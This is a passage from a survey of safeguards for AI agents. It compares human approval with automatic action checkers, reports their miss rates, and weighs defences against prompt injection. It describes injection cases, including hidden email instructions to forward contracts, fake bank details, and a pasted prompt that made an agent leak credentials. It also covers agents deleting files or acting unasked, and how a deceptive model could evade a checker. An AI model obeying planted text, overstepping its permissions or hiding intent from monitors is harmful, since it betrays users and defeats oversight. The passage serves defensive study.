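Limits can make agents less useful. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents help more when they need less guidance, and Casper and Mindermann think people cannot approve every action as tasks grow longer. Defenders of limits reply that only a few steps need them. They can also point out that doubts about reliability are already holding back adoption, so a trusted limit might increase the use of agents. How much a limit reduces usefulness depends heavily on which steps it covers. Confirming a $31 egg order would have taken Fowler a few seconds, but confirming each of several hundred tool calls would remove most of the reason to use an agent.

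The strict version of the view, that agents which write and run their own code have no clear benefit, is harder to defend now that so many programmers rely on them. Mitchell and colleagues also considered a broader claim, that fully autonomous general AI could help to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They replied that people should always keep some control over such a system, but they did not show how much of the benefit would remain with that control in place.

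Users also remove limits, sometimes because of approval fatigue. Some had given Codex full access before it deleted their files. In its security advice for OpenClaw, Huawei Cloud warns against granting permissions with a single click to save time. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may also push companies to cut back on safeguards that are slow or expensive to build.

The usual reply is to put the limit where neither the agent nor a tired user can easily switch it off, such as in the cloud service that runs the agent. This works for a product that one company controls, but less well for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which anyone can install on their own computer and configure as they like. A certificate would not stop these agents either, though a bank or an email provider could refuse to deal with agents that lack one.

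A single level of autonomy also doesn't suit every action. Emily might be happy for her agent to read and label messages all day but want to be able to veto deletions, so a cap strict enough for deleting would be a nuisance for labelling. Feng, McDonald and Zhang partly allow for this, since their approver level lets users list the actions that need consent. Casper and Mindermann report that Singapore's media regulator suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified. OpenAI similarly designed Operator to ask before actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks.

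Operator nevertheless bought Fowler's eggs without asking. Limits that vary by action depend on recognizing which actions are high-stakes, and renumbering pages would not have looked high-stakes to most people. Letting agents earn autonomy has a similar weakness, because a good record only shows how an agent behaves in the conditions it has already faced. Yue's agent, for example, had behaved well for weeks before she gave it her real inbox.

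## The view that automatic checks can replace step-by-step approval

Companies that make coding agents mostly accept that an agent's destructive commands should be checked, but they doubt that the user should do the checking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, all argue that people who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. Their alternative is a second AI model that judges risky actions before they run, so that the agent can keep working and the user hears only about the exceptions.

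### Why the companies want fewer prompts

Claude Code's users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic published the design of its checker, called auto mode, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic acknowledges this, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of single actions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to run some tests.

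The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

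For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automatic checker is no check. A sandbox would protect them, but Anthropic considers it a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue for separating the job of carrying out a task from the job of reviewing actions. An agent optimized to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

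### One request through auto mode

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in auto mode and types "clean up my branches". The agent reads the project's notes on which branches are in use, edits a file that lists them, and then issues a command to delete a dozen branches from the shared server. The design Anthropic published in March handles each of these steps differently.

Reading the notes can't change anything, so it falls in the first tier, which runs without review. This tier covers a fixed list of safe tools and any actions the user has approved in advance through rules in the settings. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules, such as the ones for Python, because otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would never reach the checker.

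Before the text of the notes reaches the agent, a separate scanner checks it for passages that resemble an attempt to hijack the agent. If the scanner finds one, it leaves the passage in and adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

The edit to the list falls in the second tier, which covers changes to files inside the project folder. Auto mode allows these without review because the developer can inspect them later through version control. This keeps routine coding fast, but the later inspection requires an intact project history, and the September deletion of 48,000 files also damaged the project's history.

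The delete command goes to the third tier, along with other shell commands, web requests, external tools and operations outside the project folder. Here the checker, another Claude model, decides in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the checker rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

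The checker sees only the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the checker, for example with a claim that the user has already agreed. It removes the tools' output because an attacker's text would appear there. If a planted instruction does take over the agent, the checker still compares the resulting command with what the user asked for, without having read the planted instruction.

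However, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found the dozen branch names in a list or made them up. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's explanations and tool output, it became worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The checker is supposed to judge what a command would do, regardless of how it looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the checker evaluates the script. This would not necessarily have protected the developer whose mirror contained 614 junctions, because the script's text might not show where they lead. Anthropic has since begun giving the checker some information that a command's text may not show. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now looks for such work and shows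 the checker what it found.

An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent, which receives its instructions as though they came from the user, so everything the second agent does would look authorized. The checker therefore reviews the assignment before the handover, while it can still compare the instructions with the user's own words, and reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back.

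### How the checker reads consent

The checker compares the delete command with a list of blocked actions, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user has said. Anthropic's instructions require the user to have authorized the action itself, so a related request such as "Clean up my branches" is not enough. The user did not mention deletion, the server or any particular branch, so the checker should block the command.

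When the checker refuses an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal as the result of the tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than bypass the block. The agent might show the developer the dozen names and ask which ones to delete. If the checker refuses three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March design, a run with no user to ask would end at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run continues without the refused action.

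The developer can also overrule many refusals by replying, but the reply has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, so approving one deletion does not approve the next.

The checker interprets prohibitions more broadly. If the developer says "don't push", the checker blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent cannot lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. However, the checker rereads the conversation each time and does not store the ban as a rule, so the ban can disappear when the harness compresses a long conversation. This is probably what happened to Yue's instruction in OpenClaw. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, which works like a conventional permission.

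By August, Anthropic had also added actions that the checker should never approve, even with the user's consent, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The default list of blocked actions has grown from more than 20 in March to more than 40. One entry covers commands on a shared cluster that affect anything beyond the job the user named, which would apply to the agent that guessed which job "cancel my job" meant.

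### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, which showed how often the checker blocks ordinary work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The results for the last two sets are miss rates, the share of dangerous actions the checker let through.

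| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850, and the full process about 40. But the second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any others. Any dangerous action it releases by mistake therefore adds to the miss rate, which rose from 6.6% to 17% for overeager actions.

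Without the second stage, auto mode would stop about one harmless action in twelve and bring back much of the interruption it was meant to remove. With the second stage, it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If these blocks were independent, an agent would have about a 55% chance of at least one in 200 ordinary actions (1 − 0.996^200). That is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a refusal, but it would be much less so if each refusal ended the session.

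The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample was not random, because it includes only actions that someone noticed, and the checker may do better or worse on the others. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the checker reads, which tends to make the score look better than it should. The figure for leaks has a narrower range, roughly 4% to 7%, but it comes from invented cases.

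Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the checker misread what the user had consented to. The company tried rewriting the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the checker on deliberately ambiguous requests. They found a much higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different workload.

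The checker has also changed since March. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and then gave the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the checker's weak points, and they were more malicious than anything an overeager agent would do.

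### Cursor's and OpenAI's versions

Cursor's checker, Auto-review, handles fewer actions because other safeguards come first. According to *Run Modes*, part of the editor's documentation, calls on the user's list of approved actions run at once, other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can, and a small model reviews the rest.

The checker that Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* can open project files before it decides, unlike Anthropic's. This helps it judge a command to run a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. But reading files also exposes the checker to text that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic's design tries to avoid.

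Gomes and McPeak report that the checker blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent gets an explanation and often finds another way, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. If the agent still judges the action appropriate, the user gets a permission prompt. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

The drop from 40% to 7% is less dramatic than it looks because the first figure is a share of actions at some companies, while the second is a share of chats among all users, and a chat counts once however many times it stops. The 4% also includes both justified and mistaken blocks. More importantly, Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. Their figures are good evidence that Auto-review seldom interrupts people, but not that it blocks the right actions, since a checker that approved everything would interrupt people even less.

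To test for dangerous actions, they labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of internal sessions and added synthetic cases, such as reading secrets or changing production data, because the worst actions rarely turn up in normal use. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the checker's decisions were inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, the usual reason was that its instructions were too vague.

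OpenAI's checker for Codex is also called Auto-review, and it too reviews only actions that would leave a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The checker approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

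Trębacz and colleagues report that the checker refused 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic tests, missing just under 10%. Anthropic reports a 17% miss rate, but on real actions that its own agents had attempted, so the two figures do not show which checker is better at catching overeager actions.

### From option to default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for customers on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It reached the Pro plan in May (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*) and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms in June (*Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*), according to Anthropic's weekly release notes. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

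On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A later version of Claude Code extended this to every plan for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users can still choose manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Cursor had already withdrawn its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on 22 May and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later.

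In March, Anthropic intended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where approving each step wasn't worth the trouble. It said switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Making auto mode the default extended it to those careful reviewers too. In August, Anthropic responded that the typical user does not review actions that carefully, and cited an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

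Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode also produce about 25% more pull requests, although some of that may reflect who chose to adopt it.

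A less discussed side effect of auto mode is that Claude Code encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. A question would have prevented many of the misreadings in the incident reports. The checker is a poor substitute because it screens for dangerous actions, not mistaken ones. If a user asks for suggestions and the agent rewrites the file instead, the checker never reviews the edit because it stays inside the project folder.

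### What the makers concede

None of the three companies presents its checker as sufficient for the most serious work. At launch, Anthropic warned that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Cursor warns that its checker can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow.

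OpenAI's testers in some cases misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed, whom Anthropic chose as success stories, make similar exceptions. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each call by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all of his coding but switches it off when the agent comments on colleagues' work.

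These people know when a task is risky, but that is harder to judge for someone who asks an app to tidy a folder of documents. If the default suits low-stakes work, users have to recognize the riskier tasks in advance.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI and has no stake in either company's checker, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he wants more independent confirmation of its results, especially against prompt injection. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that an attacker who took control could use to do harm.

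## Two views on defending agents against prompt injection

Willison's preference for agents that hold nothing an attacker could use fits what might be called the containment view of prompt injection. On this view, some text may always fool a model that reads what strangers write, so the software around the model has to limit what a fooled model can do. Others think good enough training and filters can make successful attacks rare enough to accept, which might be called the robustness view.

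Developers defend agents with reminders, filters, training and system designs. The first three suit the robustness view because they try to stop the model from obeying the attacker. System designs limit what the agent can do even when the model does obey, as the containment view recommends. Most large developers combine all four and differ mainly in which they rely on most.

Suppose Emily asks her assistant to summarize an invoice that a printing company emailed her. The assistant can read her mail, open the files in her work folder and send messages. The email also contains an instruction, in white text that Emily cannot see, to forward the contracts in her folder to an outside address. Anthropic described a similar case in November 2025, in which an email supposedly from a vendor contains instructions for an agent to forward confidential messages before doing what the user asked. If the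 attack works, Emily still gets her summary, so she has no obvious reason to check what else happened.

### Marking outside text and reminding the model

The easiest defence to add changes only the prompt. When the harness fetches the invoice email, it puts markers before and after the text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. It may also repeat Emily's request after the email, so that the model reads her instruction last. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar technique in the Gemini assistant, which surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions.

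If the marking works, the model treats the hidden request as part of the invoice and does not send the contracts. But the assistant is still able to send them, and only the model's reading of the prompt prevents it. David C says Microsoft has found that marking makes injection harder, and recommends it as a way to reduce the risk, but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, so markers may do little against a request that sounds like Emily.

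Markers and reminders add a few words to the prompt and hardly any delay. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers and tested eight defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They found that defences which work on the text are efficient but do not protect robustly against sophisticated attacks.

Reminders can also interfere when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model that ignored every instruction in an email could not do this.

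### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is usually a separate model trained to recognize attacks, and it reads the invoice email before the assistant does. If Google's filter for Gemini finds malicious instructions in everything the assistant has retrieved, Gemini gives no answer. If it finds them in only some of the files or emails, Gemini drops those and answers from the rest, and if it finds none, Gemini proceeds normally. Emily asked about a single email, so if the filter correctly detected the attack, she would probably get no summary, though she would get a notice explaining why.

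Other filters only flag the suspect passage, as Claude Code's scanner does. Emily would then get her summary, but the assistant would still read the hidden request. Filters can also check the assistant's output. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and does not load images from outside addresses, because either could carry private data to an attacker.

David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the kind of plausible deception that works on people, and that filters don't usually catch them. The hidden request in Emily's invoice might present the forwarding as a routine compliance step. To recognize it as an attack, a filter would need information about whether her company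 has such a procedure. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A filter adds at least one more model call, and a false alarm can stop the user's whole task. Shi and colleagues tried three published detectors on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. All three often missed attacks and raised false alarms, and one aborts the agent whenever it detects anything. Anthropic accepts some delay in order to scan tool results as they arrive, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. After a successful attack, the log would show only an ordinary, authorized call, so checking it later would not reveal the attack.

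### Training the model to ignore the request

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Anthropic does this by placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding Claude when it recognizes and refuses them, including those that sound official or urgent.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company also automated the attacker, training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still completed their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6. According to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google also trains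 on attacks it has generated, starting from a catalogue of attacks found by its staff, outside researchers and automated systems.

In the example of Emily's invoice, a well-trained model reads the whole email, notices that the request to forward contracts did not come from her, and writes the summary. Nobody has to predict which tools she will need or which documents she trusts. If she then asks the assistant to send the summary to her accountant, it can do so straight away.

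The developer bears most of the burden of training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (training after a model's initial learning from text). A model can also seem safer because it refuses more, so OpenAI tested for needless refusals and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. Google reports that hardening Gemini did not make it less efficient in routine work. Training therefore seems to have very little downside for users, which is probably the best argument for the robustness view.

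But the model may refuse to forward the contracts because that looks like theft, without reliably understanding that an email has no authority to give it orders. Such a model might still obey a hidden request to move one of Emily's meetings. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested for this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by giving the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's task. A capable enough attacker could still make models obey, including some that public tests had rated as robust. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs, but together they amount to ransomware.

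### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does not let any model that reads the email decide what to do next. It uses one model to plan and another to read, with ordinary software between them. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, outline the design and compare it with several others. On Emily's request it would work roughly like this:

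1. The planning model sees her request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice email, gets a summary of it and shows her the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs a summary, the interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before any action with outside effects, it checks whether a fixed policy allows that value to be used in that way.

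Even if the hidden request completely fools the reading model, the program has no line that forwards files, and the reading model can't add one. If Emily had also asked the assistant to send the summary to her accountant, the program would include a step to send it, and the interpreter would check whether text from this email is allowed to go to that address.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simple defense that separates planning from reading but leaves out CaMeL's full interpreter. The defense blocked every attack in the test, and the agent still produced a good summary in nine out of ten runs on clean pages. Ten runs is a very small sample, and the paper describes the task as a favorable case because an agent can plan to summarize a page without knowing what the page contains.

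"Deal with this invoice" would be much harder, because the planning model would have to decide in advance what to do about an overdue bill, a duplicate or a wrong amount. Its program can respond to what the reading model reports, but only in ways the planning model anticipated. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that a strict separation would stop a planning model from reading the list of open bug reports, since an attacker might have written one of them. It proposes letting the reading model pass back certain types of data that cannot carry an instruction. For example, the reading model could return the total on Emily's invoice as a number, but not a supplier's note as free text.

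### Progent: adjusting privileges during the task

Progent lets one model read and act as usual, but ordinary software checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, such as "read emails, but only from this sender".

A language model writes the first rules from Emily's request alone, before the assistant has read anything. They might allow the assistant to search for the printing company's email and open it. If the assistant then follows the hidden request and tries to forward the contracts, the call fails because no rule allows sending email. The assistant receives an error message and can still write the summary.

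Many tasks need permissions that nobody could have predicted, so the model that writes the rules can propose changes after each tool result. This gives the attacker another chance, because the hidden request might persuade that model to allow sending. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules before applying any change. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

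*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The new rules must not allow anything that the old ones blocked. A solver, software that settles such logical questions exactly, compares the two sets of rules, so a persuasive email can't influence the result. Any change that adds a permission needs approval. The developer can set the system to refuse all such changes, accept them all or send them to a person.

In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, only 6% of updates needed approval, so users would probably see few prompts. However, a user with approval fatigue might accept a harmful update. Shi and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a user who approves everything, and Progent still cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of completed tasks. The formal guarantee gives no protection in that setting, because the user approves every expansion of permissions. The protection comes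 from the model that writes the rules, which usually did not propose the permission the attacker wanted.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Having a model write the rules saves effort, but the model can make mistakes too.

### Limiting which powers an agent combines

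A developer can also apply a simpler limit before the task starts. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working on its own should have at most two of three powers within one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The rule draws partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Emily's assistant has all three, so one has to be removed. If it may read only email from senders she trusts, it probably never sees the hidden request, but it also can't summarize an invoice from a new supplier. If it has no access to her other mail or files, it has no contracts to forward. If it can send messages only to people she has approved, or only after she has read the draft, the attacker receives nothing. The assistant doesn't need her other files or the send tool to write a summary, so Emily would lose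 nothing by blocking its access to either.

A person or some other reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three powers. Meta concedes that this will not suit some of the most sought-after uses, such as background agents, where a person's approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An agent may sometimes swap powers during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

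David C passes on an even simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The printing company has no right to open Emily's folder, so an assistant reading the company's email wouldn't either. This is stricter than Meta's rule, which would allow the assistant to read the folder as long as it couldn't send anything out.

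Anthropic applies similar limits to the computer on which the agent runs. Its desktop agent Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. The code Cowork writes still runs there. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing them. Such limits can also make an agent more convenient. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could not affect anything outside the sandbox.

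Isolation also has practical drawbacks. In Cowork's first version, if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What the system designs cost

Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 openly available models. They also tested their own design, CapLite. Before reading any outside text, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything. It then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. The list for Emily's summary would be empty, so hidden text could not make the agent send a message.

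| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and CapLite each completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, which generally means more delay and a higher bill, while CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. CapLite's plans cannot loop or branch, and it has to ask the user whenever a recipient appears only in a document. In the test, these questions went unanswered and each counted as a failure, which is a little harsh, since a real user could often answer in a few seconds.

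Thirteen of the 15 models were small enough to suit running on a local computer, and many struggled to write the programs that CaMeL needs. For one of these models, 68% of the programs failed to run. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, so CaMeL would probably reduce performance less with a leading model. However, Xu and colleagues found no significant trend across all 15 models. Progent's effect on performance also depends on the model, since Shi and colleagues saw little or no loss with GPT-4o.

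Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the usual tests make strict designs look better than they are. Most test tasks specify everything in the user's request, so an agent loses little by ignoring what it reads. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or choose their next step from what they find. On tasks like these, the researchers found that agents with defences which control actions cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent, or refused so early that they were useless for complex work. None of the eight defences tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

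A strict design inconveniences users on every task, even if nobody ever attacks them. Training causes little day-to-day inconvenience but leaves a small chance of a serious loss. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude's browser extension with the model Opus 4.8. At just under that rate, an attacker who sent the invoice to 10,000 assistants could expect about eight to obey. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a changed meeting, but much harder to accept if confidential contracts are at risk.

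### Attacks that the defences leave open

Suppose the attacker drops the hidden request and instead writes, where Emily can see it, that the printing company has changed banks and that payments should go to a new account. The assistant summarizes this accurately, and Emily pays the attacker herself. Reminders and training do not help much, because the text doesn't instruct the assistant to do anything, and a filter would have to detect that the statement is false. CaMeL runs its program as planned, and Progent has no forbidden call to block.

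*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the attacker's goal matches the kind of task the user has set, such as answering a question from a document, prompt injection becomes disinformation and many existing defences stop working.

The designers of these systems mostly admit this. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the agent's text, which they regard as a problem for the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* lists this exclusion among Progent's main limitations. Xu and colleagues left one AgentDojo attack out of their success rates because it only adds a sentence to the final answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent. CapLite also does not control the wording of messages, so a permitted email to Emily's accountant could repeat the false bank details.

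Meta lists misinformation among the "lower consequence" outcomes that its rule does not cover. That label seems right for a misleading restaurant review, but not for a misleading invoice. The best protection against a misleading invoice is still to call the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account.

Model-level defences also have trouble when the attacker's instructions come through the user. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Training teaches a model to obey its user, and the user had entered this instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have helped.

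Those limits also fail when they are looser than their designers realize. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork needs that service to work. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, and observes that the established sandboxing software worked while the part it built itself failed. CaMeL and Progent would be exposed to similar errors, since both enforce policies that a person or model has to get right.

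### Where the developers and agencies stand

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closest to a pure containment view. David C, writing for the agency, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special access for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent has, and to constrain the agent with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. He still recommends marking text from outside sources and monitoring for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is refining an attack.

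Meta also favours containment, but its rule applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Meanwhile, it is researching whether other AI models could take over the supervision that the rule requires.

OpenAI makes the strongest case for training, but it doesn't rely on training alone. By its count, only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections (a term that usually means attacks in the user's own message) succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol. On several tests of indirect injection, its latest model scores above 97%. Yet in December 2025 the company said that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Its March 2026 guidance compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some callers will inevitably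 deceive them. OpenAI says that training defeats most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT. For the rest, Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and blocks the transfer or asks the user.

Google puts the most emphasis on layers of defence. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google's fixed rules cover user confirmation, links and the order in which an agent may use its tools, and staff can update them faster than they can retrain a model. In a white paper quoted by SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind describes the more modest aim of combining training with outside defences to make attacks more expensive and easier to detect. Kurakin and colleagues do not think that training has solved the problem either, but their conclusion differs from the NCSC's. They call for continued automated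 attacks on models before release, so that defences keep up with more capable attackers.

Anthropic has published some of the best results for models trained to resist prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. But Anthropic's engineers advise developers to design the agent's surroundings to contain it before trying to steer its behaviour, because protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". They would also match the isolation to the user. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Code may ask for permission to leave its sandbox. Anthropic argues that Cowork's users, who can't be expected to read commands, need a boundary that stays in place whatever they click.

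## Whether more autonomy brings more harm or a different kind of harm

Mitchell and colleagues expect risk to grow as users hand over control, while the companies that make coding agents think a good automatic checker can keep that risk low. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted hundreds of incident records by how much the agent was doing on its own. They concluded that autonomy changes the kind of failure that occurs. It is harder to establish whether autonomy also makes failures more common.

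### How 3,754 records became 695 incidents

The researchers started from two public databases that collect press reports of AI systems causing harm or controversy, the AIAAIC Repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the linked reports, they excluded 135 records that did not involve an agent, 52 that involved no actual failure, and 68 that had nothing to do with how an agent and a person interacted. That left 695 records.

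They also checked 280 of the records the search passed over, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed more than 200 incidents, although none of the 23 needed a new category.

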